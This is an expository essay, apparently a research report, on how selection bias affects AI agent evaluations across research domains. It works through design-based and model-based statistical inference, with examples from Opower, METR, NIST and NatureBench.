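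When two agents are tested on the same domains, the selection bias cancels out of the comparison if it inflates both agents' scores equally. *In models we trust* (2023), a paper on selection in psychology, analyses a similar case, in which researchers measure the same people under two conditions. The estimated difference between the conditions is biased if some unmodelled trait affects who takes part and also affects the two results differently.

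For agents, that trait could again be public data. Suppose agent A fails 10% of the time in fields with public data and 34% elsewhere, while agent B fails 15% and 25% of the time. On a suite drawn only from fields with public data, A's failure rate is five points lower. But across all 250 fields, A fails 24% of the time and B 21%.

### Programmes whose later sites became known

People who evaluate social programmes have the same problem. Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2013) note in *External Validity in Policy Evaluations that Choose Sites Purposively* that most evaluations choose their sites without a random draw. In a few cases, researchers later learned what happened at the sites that weren't chosen.

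The best-documented case comes from Opower, an American company that worked with electricity suppliers to send households reports comparing their consumption with their neighbours' and giving tips on saving energy. Nearly all its programmes were randomised trials in which some households received no reports. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used results from 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households, to test whether the first ten sites could predict the next 101.

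Results from the first ten sites did not accurately predict savings at the later ones. Households at the first ten sites cut their electricity use by 1.7% on average, but those at the later sites cut theirs by only 1.26%. Allcott used data on half a million households to adjust for differences between the early and later sites, such as income, house size and type of heating. One method of adjustment predicted savings at the later sites that were 0.41 percentage points too high, which was no real improvement on using the raw average. The other did worse than the raw average, with a prediction 0.66 points too high. Homes with electric heating saved more, and the later sites had more of them, so this method predicted that savings would rise, but they fell. For a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

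A rough calculation from Allcott's figures gives an r of about 0.27, with the 111 sites as the population and the first ten as the tested ones. The sign is positive because the outcome is savings, where higher is better. A random draw of ten sites would typically give about 0.1. Average savings at the first ten sites were somewhat more than 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average. If a test suite's domains were equally unrepresentative, with s at 0.20, the suite would understate failure by about 17 percentage points.

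Hardly anyone deliberately chose the electricity suppliers where the letters would work best. According to Opower's president, neither the company nor its first partners had much idea whether the programme would work at scale. The founders began with people they knew and cold-called other suppliers that might be interested. Suppliers in wealthy, environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Non-profit suppliers tended to join before profit-making ones, where the effects were smaller. Suppliers also did some deliberate targeting, often starting with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. Opower's recruitment seems much like the way builders recruit scientists for test suites, and it suggests that selection can bias results even when no one is trying to make them look good.

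Adding more sites improved the predictions little. Allcott added sites in the order they had started and calculated how well their average predicted the average of all 111. The predictions came close to those from a random draw only when all but the last 10 to 30 sites were included. Known features of the suppliers, such as size and ownership, explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

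Allcott also gives a medical example closer to the safety question. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. They admitted only hospitals and surgeons that had experience with the procedure and low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. A later study of a wider set of hospitals found significantly higher death rates at those that had not taken part in the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients.

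The evidence is mixed. Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016), in *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, studied Reading First, a US federal programme for teaching reading. Their data let them estimate the programme's effect in a whole population of school districts. (The data covered every district in nine states, according to *Assessing Methods to Reduce the External Validity Bias*, a conference paper that uses the same data.) The researchers also had lists of the districts that took part in 11 evaluations of other education programmes, none of which chose its districts at random. For each list, they estimated Reading First's effect in those districts alone and compared it with the effect in the whole population.

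On average, the hand-picked districts understated the effect by 0.10 standard deviations of test scores. A programme that raised scores by that much would have appeared to do nothing. Selection would therefore have made Reading First look less effective than it was, whereas it made Opower's letters look more effective. The result is partly hypothetical, because nobody had picked these districts to evaluate Reading First, and a team recruiting for that purpose might have ended up with different ones.

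A third case shows no sign of the expected bias. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* reviews pilots of employment and welfare policies in England and finds that districts with features likely to enlarge a policy's effect were no more likely than others to end up in a pilot. Only about four in ten studies reported the variables used to choose districts, so readers of the other studies had little chance of checking for this bias themselves.

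These cases make it hard to dismiss selection bias as merely theoretical, but their numbers don't carry over to research agents. Opower sent much the same letter everywhere, while developers replace their agents every few months. Some of the decline at Opower's later sites may also reflect the passage of time rather than selection, for example if households had already bought efficient light bulbs by the time the letters arrived. All 111 sites did eventually join, so Allcott had to estimate the effect at suppliers that never joined, and expected it to be even smaller. Many research fields have likewise never been tested, and some could never be part of a test suite.

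### Evidence from AI agents

The closest thing to a comparison of AI agents across many domains is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR had first measured this on software and research tasks, and wanted to know whether other domains looked similar. It estimated time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks rather than running new tests.

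By early to mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons doubled every two to six months in the software and reasoning domains, but only about every 20 months in Tesla's self-driving system. These models are now well out of date, but in January 2026 METR still gave the same gap for visual computer use, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

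Such gaps can be roughly converted into failure rates. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, the average on its own tasks. On that assumption, if an agent fails half the time on software tasks of a given length, and its horizon for visual computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter, it would fail 96% to 98% of the time on computer-use tasks of the same length.

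This is evidence about s. Failure rates can differ enormously between domains, even for the same model, so a biased choice of domains could do a great deal of damage. (Software and visual computer use are much further apart than, say, two branches of chemistry, so s for a list of research fields may well be smaller.)

The comparison contains no estimate of r. METR included only benchmarks that had public scores for many leading agents and some way to estimate how long the tasks take humans, so every domain in the comparison had already attracted a good deal of testing. Only one of them, visual computer use, had very short horizons, and METR says it can't tell whether other domains like that will catch up or stagnate. It also points out that the comparison mostly lacks the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

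METR expects all benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same domain. It also thinks benchmark builders may favour domains where they expect progress soon, which would make AI seem to improve faster than it does overall. But it doesn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is, or whether that gap is growing.

Neither METR's comparison nor the experiments by Liu and colleagues measures the selection effect. Liu and colleagues come closer in one respect, because they measured performance in environments the model hadn't trained in. But they chose all four from well-known public benchmarks, so their "unseen" domains are also ones that people often test. To estimate r for a research agent, somebody would need failure rates from fields that builders normally pass over. Opower got equivalent data almost by accident, because it kept running trials as it expanded.

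## Inference that rests on a random draw of domains

A random draw of domains would give an evaluator results from some of the fields that suite builders normally pass over. Statisticians call inference from such a draw design-based, because all its probabilities come from the design of the draw. *Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations* (Sterba, 2009) explains how it works. Applied to research domains, it has four steps.

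1. The evaluator writes down the frame, the full list of domains the claim is about. (Which list to use is a separate choice.)
2. The evaluator gives every domain on the list a known inclusion probability above zero.
3. A random mechanism picks the domains, and the evaluator tests all of them.
4. The evaluator calculates an estimate and its standard error from the results and the design of the draw.

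Nobody has to judge which domains resemble each other or assume anything about how failure rates are distributed.

### What is random

In this framework, the agent's failure rate in each domain is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it, and only the selection of domains is random. Suppose the frame has four domains, and the agent fails 10% of the time in astronomy, 20% in chemistry, 30% in ecology and 60% in virology. The true average is 30%. An evaluator draws two domains, with every pair equally likely.

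| Domains drawn | Average failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Astronomy, chemistry | 15% |
| Astronomy, ecology | 20% |
| Chemistry, ecology | 25% |
| Astronomy, virology | 35% |
| Chemistry, virology | 40% |
| Ecology, virology | 45% |

No draw gives exactly 30%, but the six results average 30%, so the method is unbiased. The standard error is the typical distance of these results from 30%, about 11 percentage points. It measures how much the result varies with which domains are drawn, and it would be the same size even if the agent behaved identically on every run.

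### Neyman and the Italian census

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman set out this approach in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). Official statisticians at the time considered random selection and purposive selection equally good. In purposive selection, an expert picks a sample to resemble the population. Neyman's main example was a purposive sample chosen by the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani, who had to decide which records of the 1921 census to keep before the rest were destroyed.

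Gini and Galvani kept 29 of Italy's 214 districts, chosen so that seven averages matched those of the whole country. According to Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, the sample differed substantially from the country in other ways. Gini and Galvani concluded that sampling itself was unreliable, but Neyman blamed the purposive selection. Their method assumed a straight-line relationship between the matched features and the quantity being estimated. When Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate, one of the matched features, the line was far from straight.

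Gini and Galvani had considered a random draw, but calculated that 29 random districts had only about an 8% chance of coming close enough to the true average income. Neyman replied that their units were too large. The districts contained 8,354 communes, and he suggested drawing communes at random within every district. He thought a sample of 3,000 small units much safer than one of the same total size made up of 30 large units. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who can run 200 tasks would do better to spread them over many of OpenAlex's 4,516 topics than to concentrate them in a few of its 26 fields, if setting up that many topics is practical.

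### Unequal chances of selection

Some domains cost much more to test than others, so an evaluator may want to draw fewer of them. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to correct for unequal chances. Write yₖ for the failure rate in domain k, πₖ for its inclusion probability and N for the number of domains on the list. The estimate of the average failure rate is

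(1/N) × the sum of yₖ/πₖ over the domains drawn.

Domain k enters the sum with probability πₖ and, when it does, contributes yₖ/πₖ. Its average contribution over all possible draws is therefore yₖ, and these averages add up to the true total for all N domains.

In the earlier example, 100 of 250 domains have public data, and the agent fails 10% of the time in those and 30% in the other 150. Suppose the evaluator draws ten of the 100, which gives each an inclusion probability of 0.10, and three of the 150, which gives each 0.02. Dividing by these probabilities makes each of the ten count for 10 domains and each of the three for 50. If the drawn domains show the same failure rates as their groups, the estimate is

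(10 × 10 × 0.10 + 3 × 50 × 0.30)/250 = 22%.

The plain average of the 13 results is under 15%, because it gives the cheap domains too much weight.

The correction makes the estimate more sensitive to chance results in the expensive domains. If one of the three had scored 60% instead of 30%, the estimate would have risen by 6 points, while the same change in one of the ten would have raised it by 1.2. When every domain has the same chance of being drawn, n/N for a draw of n domains out of N, the formula reduces to the ordinary average, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* points out.

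A domain's inclusion probability is separate from its weight in the target population. A company that cares about expected use can multiply each yₖ/πₖ by the domain's share of use and leave out the 1/N. Alternatively, it can make each domain's chance of selection proportional to its share of use, and then the plain average of the results estimates the use-weighted failure rate.

### Twenty domains from a list of 250

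If every domain has the same chance, the standard error is

s × √((1 − f)/n),

where s is again the standard deviation of failure rates between domains and f the share of the list that the evaluator tests. The factor 1 − f is there because an evaluator who tests the whole list has no sampling error left. For 20 subfields from a list of 250, with s at 0.20, f is 0.08 and the standard error is 0.20 × √(0.92/20), or 4.3 percentage points.

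| Domains drawn, out of 250 | Standard error | 95% margin on either side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8.9 points | 25 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 14 points |
| 20 | 4.3 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 125 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

So if the agent fails 20% of the time in the 20 drawn subfields, the evaluator can say that it probably fails between 11% and 29% of the time across all 250. (The margins allow for having to estimate s from the drawn domains.)

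These margins depend on an approximation that works well in large samples but can fail in small ones. In the earlier example, an agent acts unsafely in 5% of tasks in 230 domains and 70% in the other 20, so the overall average is about 10%. A random draw of 20 domains has an 18% chance of missing all the bad ones, and the evaluator would then report 5% with a standard error near zero. The limit for clean records is more reliable here, because after 20 domains with no bad ones it still allows for up to 14% of domains being bad, which includes the true share of 8%. This limit assumes that the tested domains come from the population the claim is about, and a random draw ensures that they do.

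Sterba explains that this framework connects drawn and undrawn units only through the fact that both had a chance of selection. An evaluator therefore learns little from the draw about any particular undrawn field, and nothing about fields that aren't on the list.

The choice of tasks is a further problem. In Sterba's example of a student survey, investigators draw schools at random and then draw students from each school's register, but nobody has a register of all the tasks in ecology. Unless someone makes one, "the failure rate in ecology" can only mean the rate on the tasks this team would build there, which may be tidier than an ecologist's real work.

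### More tasks or more domains

The 4.3-point figure assumes that the evaluator measures each domain's failure rate exactly. With a limited number of tasks, there is some extra error, and survey statisticians use the design effect to show how much more tasks would help. With m tasks in each domain, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in task results that comes from differences between domains. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of tasks that would be equally informative if each came from an independently drawn domain.

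If the agent fails 20% of the time overall, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16. The variance between domains is 0.20², or 0.04, so ρ is 0.25. The table leaves out the small correction for the length of the list.

| Design | Total tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 domains, 10 tasks each | 200 | 3.25 | 62 |
| 20 domains, 60 tasks each | 1,200 | 15.75 | 76 |
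| 25 domains, 10 tasks each | 250 | 3.25 | 77 |

Adding 50 tasks to each of the 20 domains takes a thousand new tasks and helps slightly less than adding five domains with ten tasks each. A domain never provides more information than 1/ρ independent tasks (four here), however many tasks it has.

An evaluator who ignores the design effect and treats the 1,200 tasks as independent will report a standard error of 1.2 points instead of the correct 4.6. The understatement can be large even when ρ is small. In a simulation by Sterba with a within-group correlation of 0.15, ignoring the grouping made one standard error 55% too small.

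A new domain costs more than a new task, since it may need its own expert, data and software. If setting up a domain costs as much as building c tasks, the most economical number of tasks per domain is √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ at 0.25, that number is 6 when c is 12, and still only 12 when c is 48.

### Domains that nobody can test

Some domains may have no chance of selection, for example because the data are classified or because a mistake by the agent could hurt somebody. The Horvitz-Thompson formula divides by the inclusion probability, so it can't be applied to domains where that probability is zero. Weights can correct for a low chance of selection, but Zhao (2020) points out in *Sample representation in the social sciences* that nothing can make the data look as if units with no chance could have contributed.

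Suppose such domains make up 40% of the population, and the agent fails 10% of the time in the rest. The overall failure rate could be between 6% (if the agent never fails in the untestable domains) and 46% (if it always does). Drawing more of the testable domains makes the 10% estimate more precise but doesn't narrow this range. If the 10% is itself uncertain, say between 5% and 15%, the range widens to between 3% and 49%.

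The evaluator can restrict the claim to the testable 60%, which is honest but may leave out the domains people worry about most. It is often better to ask whether the other domains are impossible to test or only expensive. If they are 100 of 250 domains and the evaluator can pay to test four of them at random, each has an inclusion probability of 0.04 instead of zero. If s is 0.20 among them, an extra standard error of about 4 points in the overall rate replaces the 40-point gap. Because four is a very small sample, the margin of error would be roughly 12 points on either side, which is still a large improvement.

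### Drawn domains without a task

An evaluator may also draw a domain and then find that nobody can build a task for it. Survey researchers have the same problem, called nonresponse, when people don't answer. A well-known example is the *Literary Digest* poll before the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine contacted more than 10 million people, heard back from 2.4 million, and predicted that Alf Landon would win with 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. According to Zhao, many people think the main cause of the error was the failure to deal with nonresponse.

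Suppose the evaluator draws 20 domains, builds tasks for 14 and finds that the agent fails 10% of the time in those. The average failure rate over all 20 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on the other six, even before accounting for sampling error. The six domains where the evaluator couldn't build tasks do suggest that tasks are impossible to build in roughly 30% of the list.

Replacing the six with fields where building tasks is easier would exclude the hard-to-test fields again, and the sample would no longer be random. Zhao describes a better remedy from surveys, which is to approach the people who didn't respond in a different way, perhaps with a visit instead of a letter. In testing an agent, this could mean having experts grade the work when no program can, or running the test inside a hospital that won't release its records.

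Rigid rules about task format would make nonresponse very high. *NatureBench* produced 90 tasks from about 2,500 research articles. Under the same rules, a random draw of 20 of those articles would yield less than one usable task on average.

Evaluators can also give more weight to the domains they tested, but this assumes that the missing domains would have had similar results, which the random draw does not justify. Valliant (2022), in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, concludes that survey statisticians can't avoid models altogether, because nonresponse and gaps in the frame are outside their control.

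### Suites built by filtering

The builders of a filtered suite can't calculate a design-based standard error afterwards, because they didn't select the tasks at random. Neyman wrote that without random variation or random sampling there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors". *NatureBench* applied rules to 2,500 articles, and 90 became tasks. If the team applied the same rules to the same articles again, it would end up with much the same tasks, so an article that breaks the rules has essentially no chance of selection, rather than a 3.6% chance (90 out of 2,500).

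Drawing tasks at random from the finished suite doesn't help much. An evaluator who runs an agent on a random 30 of the 90 tasks can estimate its score on all 90, but not on tasks outside the suite. The evaluator can also try to estimate each field's chance of entering the suite from features such as the availability of public data. That requires a model of how the builders chose fields, and it still can't help with fields that had no chance of being included.

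In official surveys too, Valliant says, statisticians often use the formula for a different design from the one they carried out, a method he calls "pretend it's something else". In his example, they had at least picked units from a list at a regular interval. Treating a filtered suite as a random sample requires a much stronger assumption.

Of the suites described earlier, only *InfiniteScienceGym* uses a random draw, and its projects are simulated. Anyone with its taxonomy can calculate the inclusion probabilities.

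### When only a few domains are affordable

Random draws are least attractive when the evaluator can test only a handful of domains. Suppose 100 of the 250 domains need a laboratory, and the agent fails 30% of the time in those and 10% in the others, or 18% overall. A random draw of five domains has about a 1 in 13 chance of including no laboratory domains. An evaluator who gets such a draw can see the omission and should expect the result to understate failure, and it helps little that the method is right on average over all possible draws.

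The statistician Richard Royall made this objection from around 1970. He argued that inference should depend on the sample in hand, and should use a model of how results relate to known features to draw conclusions about the rest of the population. Valliant gives a simple case in which results rise in proportion to some feature. A given sample's expected error is then proportional to the difference between the sample's average on that feature and the population's. With a random draw, this difference shrinks no faster than the standard error as the sample grows, so the usual confidence interval is wrong for a badly balanced sample, even a large one.

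Royall recommended balanced samples, in which the average of each relevant feature equals its average in the population. According to Zhao, Royall and Jay Herson showed in 1973 that many estimates from such samples remain unbiased even if the model behind them is wrong in various ways. A balanced sample of five fields for the agent would have three computational fields and two laboratory ones, the same proportions as in the full list.

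Zhao defends purposive selection for a more practical reason. Most social scientists can't draw a random sample of humanity, and a theory that treats all non-random samples as equally bad gives them no reason to improve theirs, so they use whichever students are nearby. If they had to name the features that matter and balance their samples on them, others could challenge the list and add to it. Zhao also points out that survey teams with random samples adjust for imbalance anyway. One large American mental health survey drew a sample that was 47.5% male from a population 49.1% male, and gave the men more weight.

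This argument applies well to research agents, because most teams are in the same position as Zhao's social scientists. Zhao is less convincing in claiming that studies balanced on different features can be combined as if one sample were balanced on all of them. Two suites, one balanced on laboratory work and the other on type of data, may produce results that agree even though both leave out every field with confidential records.

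Defenders of random draws reply that balance only prevents mismatches on the features somebody thought of. The Italian districts matched the country on seven features and still misrepresented it on others. Valliant recalls a 1983 simulation by Morris Hansen and two colleagues in which a small error in the model caused an important bias, though other statisticians criticised the study. Little (2012), in *Calibrated Bayes, an Alternative Inferential Paradigm for Official Statistics*, prefers to base inference on models but still values random selection because it makes selection ignorable by design, not by assumption.

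Evaluators can also get much of the balance Royall wanted by stratifying, or dividing the list into groups and drawing at random within each. With 20 domains, they could draw 12 of the 150 computational fields and eight of the 100 laboratory ones, so that no draw could miss the laboratory fields. If s is 0.20 across the whole list, the standard error falls from 4.3 to 3.7 points, about as much as if they had drawn six more domains. Neyman showed that the best design draws more heavily from groups with more varied results, in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. The Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had published this rule in 1923, as Neyman later acknowledged. If the standard deviation were 0.10 among the computational fields and 0.25 among the laboratory ones, 12 or 13 of the 20 domains should come from the laboratory group, and evaluators would have to weight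 each group's average by its share of the list.

Newer methods balance several features at once. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, treat randomisation and the restriction to well-balanced samples as compatible principles. *In Search of the Most Balanced Sampling Design* (2026) scores each possible sample by how unbalanced it is, then searches for the sample selection probabilities that minimise the average score while keeping every unit's intended inclusion probability. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to draw 20 domains from 250, so in practice an algorithm can only approximate the best design.

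Since a sample can be both balanced and randomly selected, the remaining disagreement is about whether to let a person choose among the balanced samples. There are about 2.7 billion ways to pick three computational and two laboratory fields from the list. A developer who knows where its agent does well could pick five perfectly balanced fields that make the agent look better than it is, and might do so without meaning to. Drawing lots among the balanced sets has no downside and prevents this, especially if someone outside the company makes the draw.

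With five domains, however, the margin of error is still around 25 points no matter who makes the draw, or a little less with stratification. An evaluator who can test only five would probably learn more by following Deming's advice to choose fields that differ as much as possible, and should report five separate results instead of an average with a standard error.

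## Inference that rests on a model of domains

Most evaluators work with a suite that somebody else has already filtered, so they can't draw its domains at random. To attach a margin of error to a claim about untested domains, they need probabilities from a source other than random sampling. Model-based inference derives these probabilities from an assumption about how the domains' results arose.

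### Results as the output of a process

An evaluator who draws domains at random treats the agent's failure rate in each of 250 domains as a fixed number, so only the draw is random. A model-based analyst takes the choice of domains as given and treats the 250 failure rates as outcomes of a random process, which statisticians call a superpopulation. This process could have produced different rates and could produce more domains. According to Valliant, the fundamental idea of the approach is to calculate averages and variances with respect to such a process.

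The superpopulation model treats scientific fields' failure rates as if they were drawn at random, although nobody thinks they actually are. This assumption lets researchers state, in equations that other people can dispute, how the tested rates bear on the untested ones.

In *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, Royall explains why a model seemed natural to him. An evaluator who has tested 20 of 250 domains already knows 20 of the rates, so estimating the overall average means predicting the average of the other 230. That prediction depends mainly on how the untested rates relate to the tested ones, and less on each domain's chance of being sampled.

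### A hierarchical model

The usual model for this problem has two levels. In domain d, the agent's true failure rate is p_d and the number of tasks is n_d.

1. Within a domain, each task fails with probability p_d, independently of the others, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution.
2. Between domains, logit(p_d) = μ + u_d, where the domain effects u_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ².

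The logit of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It turns a rate between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, which a normal distribution needs. The number μ describes a typical domain, and τ describes how much domains differ. (τ² is the between-domain variance again, measured on the logit scale.)

The prediction for a new domain follows in three steps.

1. The new domain's effect comes from the same normal distribution, so its logit has mean μ and variance τ².
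2. The evaluator only has an estimate of μ, with some standard error e. This adds e² to the variance.
3. The 95% range for the new logit is therefore the estimate of μ plus or minus 1.96 × √(τ² + e²), and converting both ends back from logits gives a range of failure rates.

Suppose an evaluator measures 20 domains precisely, finds that the agent fails 20% of the time in a typical one, and takes τ to be 1. Then e is 1/√20, or 0.22, and the range for a twenty-first domain is 3% to 65%. Testing more domains shrinks e but doesn't change τ, so the range would never get much narrower. The average failure rate over all domains is about 24%, higher than the typical 20%, because a domain's failure rate can be much further above 20% than below it.

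At the second level, the analyst treats the domain effects as independent draws from a single distribution, which makes the domains exchangeable. A random draw of domains would have guaranteed exchangeability, but here the analyst assumes it, for the untested domains as well as the tested ones. Little (2022), in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, uses the same kind of model for groups of people in a survey and calls exchangeability of the group averages a "non-trivial assumption".

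Little also shows how to weaken the exchangeability assumption. The analyst can replace μ with a regression, such as μ + β × c_d, where c_d is 1 if domain d needs a laboratory and 0 if it doesn't. Exchangeability then has to hold only for the variation the regression leaves unexplained. This is a form of conditional exchangeability, and it uses the data more efficiently than splitting the suite into groups, because the regression draws on all the domains at once. But the analyst has to assume that the features' effects are additive, so that needing a laboratory hurts an agent's performance equally in fields with public data and fields without.

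The normal distribution is a further assumption. By de Finetti's theorem, an endless exchangeable supply of domains behaves like draws from some distribution of rates, but that distribution need not be normal. With a typical rate of 20% and τ at 1, the normal model puts only about 1% of domains above a failure rate of 70%. If the agent nearly always fails in a separate cluster of fields, the real share could be many times larger, and a suite with no domains from that cluster would not reveal this.

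### When the analyst can ignore how domains were chosen

The model so far describes results and leaves out how domains got into the suite. Donald Rubin, an American statistician, worked out in the 1970s when this omission is harmless. Let y be the failure rates in all domains, z the recorded features of those domains, and R the list of which ones the evaluator tested. Little writes the joint model as a product:

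f(R, y | z) = f(y | z) × f(R | z, y).

The first factor is the model of results, and the second describes selection. Selection is ignorable if the second factor doesn't depend on y once z is known, so that

f(R | z, y) = f(R | z),

and if the unknown quantities that govern selection are separate from those that govern the results. (Rubin's full condition is slightly looser and lets selection depend on results the evaluator has already seen.) To get the probability of what the evaluator actually observed, one sums over all possible values of the untested rates. If selection is ignorable, its factor is the same in every term and comes out of the sum, leaving only the model of results for the tested domains. The analyst can then estimate μ and τ as if the choice of domains had never been in question.

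A random draw satisfies this condition by construction, because it does not depend on failure rates. Little credits Rubin with giving Bayesian statisticians a reason to randomise. Randomising saves them from having to model the selection process.

A fixed rule can also satisfy the condition. If builders admit only fields with public data, and z records which fields have public data, then selection depends on z alone and is ignorable, so the analyst doesn't need to model the builders' behaviour. But the suite still has no results from fields without public data, so the analyst can't tell from it how much worse the agent does there. The data can't estimate a coefficient for public data, and leaving public data out of the regression assumes that it makes no difference.

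The condition fails when results influence which domains are tested in a way the features don't capture. This happens, for example, when a company drops its ecology tasks after an early version of the agent does badly on them, or when builders choose fields they sense will "work" but can't say how they know.

Analysts can at least calculate how much such selection would matter. Little describes a method he developed with Rebecca Andridge, which needs a proxy, meaning some quantity that is known for every unit and correlates with the result. For research agents, the proxy might be experts' forecasts of the failure rate in each of 250 domains. Suppose that 20 domains have been tested with an average failure rate of 20%, that forecasts and results correlate at 0.5 in those 20 and vary equally, and that the forecasts average 10 points higher in the untested domains. The method then gives an overall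 failure rate for each assumption about selection:

- 25% if selection depends on the forecasts alone;
- 29% if it depends equally on the forecasts and the true failure rates;
- 38% if it depends on the true failure rates alone.

The data don't show which assumption is right. A better proxy would bring the three answers closer together, so good forecasts of where an agent will struggle are valuable even to someone who never tests them.

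### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended models of this kind to AI evaluators in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

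They evaluated 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (biology, chemistry and physics questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They then compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the hierarchical model above. Their mixed models assign random effects to questions, not to domains.

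Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy were similar, but the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy because the benchmark's questions are only some of those its authors might have written. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed models gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods but required more assumptions.

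The mixed models also showed patterns that an average hides. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models, so human judgements of difficulty may be a poor guide to where an agent will fail. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to the same question varied more between attempts on the arguments than on the tables, where they tended to get a question consistently right or consistently wrong.

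NIST defines generalized accuracy over "the broader universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark". For GPQA-Diamond, that means more questions in the style of its biology, chemistry and physics. To extend the result to an untested domain such as ecology, an evaluator has to claim that ecology questions are similar in the relevant sense, which the mixed model assumes and does not test.

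Other statisticians model domains explicitly. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, study MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They split the error in a benchmark score into a part that comes from asking a limited number of questions and a part that comes from latent differences, such as a language model's underlying strength in each subject. The second part doesn't shrink as questions are added, so the analyst has to estimate or bound it.

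The second part disappears entirely when an evaluator uses a random subset of MMLU's questions to estimate the score on the whole of MMLU, because the latent differences affect the subset and the whole equally and cancel out. The margin of error then needs no model of how subjects differ. Such a model is needed if the evaluator wants to use the same data to estimate how reliable the MMLU score itself is, and Lin and colleagues have to fit one.

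In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) apply hierarchical models to 30,859 AI agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They estimate how reliably a leaderboard ranks the underlying language models, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1. Even adding unlimited similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by no more than about 0.10, because each model had been run with only a few scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

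That projected gain rests on the assumption that the nine benchmarks behave like random draws from a population of "contemporary agent evaluations". Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that such assumed populations "delimit the inference". Their result is a good argument for testing more varied domains, but we can infer little from it about fields that contemporary agent evaluations do not cover.

### Six domains in NatureBench

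*NatureBench* reports results by domain, so it can illustrate how a hierarchical model works on a real suite. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published result on 43 of 90 tasks, a count calculated from the percentages *NatureBench* reports.

| Domain | Tasks matched | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relational reasoning | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Protein biology | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Cellular omics | 17 of 31 | 55% |
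| Physical modelling | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Molecular design | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Biomedical modelling | 3 of 14 | 21% |
| **All tasks** | **43 of 90** | **48%** |

If an evaluator treats the 90 tasks as independent draws from a large population of similar tasks, the standard error is 5.3 points and the agent's success rate is 48%, plus or minus 10 points. This margin applies to what NIST calls generalized accuracy, and it covers only new tasks drawn from the same mixture of six domains.

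The simplest way to predict the score in a seventh domain is to treat the six domain scores as draws from a normal distribution. Their average is 47% and their standard deviation is 14 points. With only six scores, the multiplier for a 95% range is 2.57 instead of 1.96, and a factor of √(1 + 1/6) allows for uncertainty about the average. The resulting range is 47% plus or minus 39 points, or about 9% to 86%, which rules out very little.

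The data also don't establish that the agent's ability varies a great deal between domains. Some domains have very few tasks, so even if the true success rate were 48% in every domain, chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 15 points between their scores, slightly more than the 14 observed. In a standard test for equal rates, a spread at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The low score in biomedical modelling isn't decisive either. A single domain with 14 tasks would have three or fewer successes about 4% of the time, but with six domains there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would score that badly.

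Subtracting the variance expected by chance from the observed variance gives a negative estimate of the between-domain variance, which cannot be negative. Little mentions this as a known problem with the standard method. A rough 95% range for τ runs from 0 to 1.4, and predictions depend heavily on where τ lies in that range.

| If τ is | Estimated success rate in biomedical modelling | 95% range for the true rate in a seventh domain |
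| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48% | 38% to 58% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 22% to 74% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 9% to 89% |
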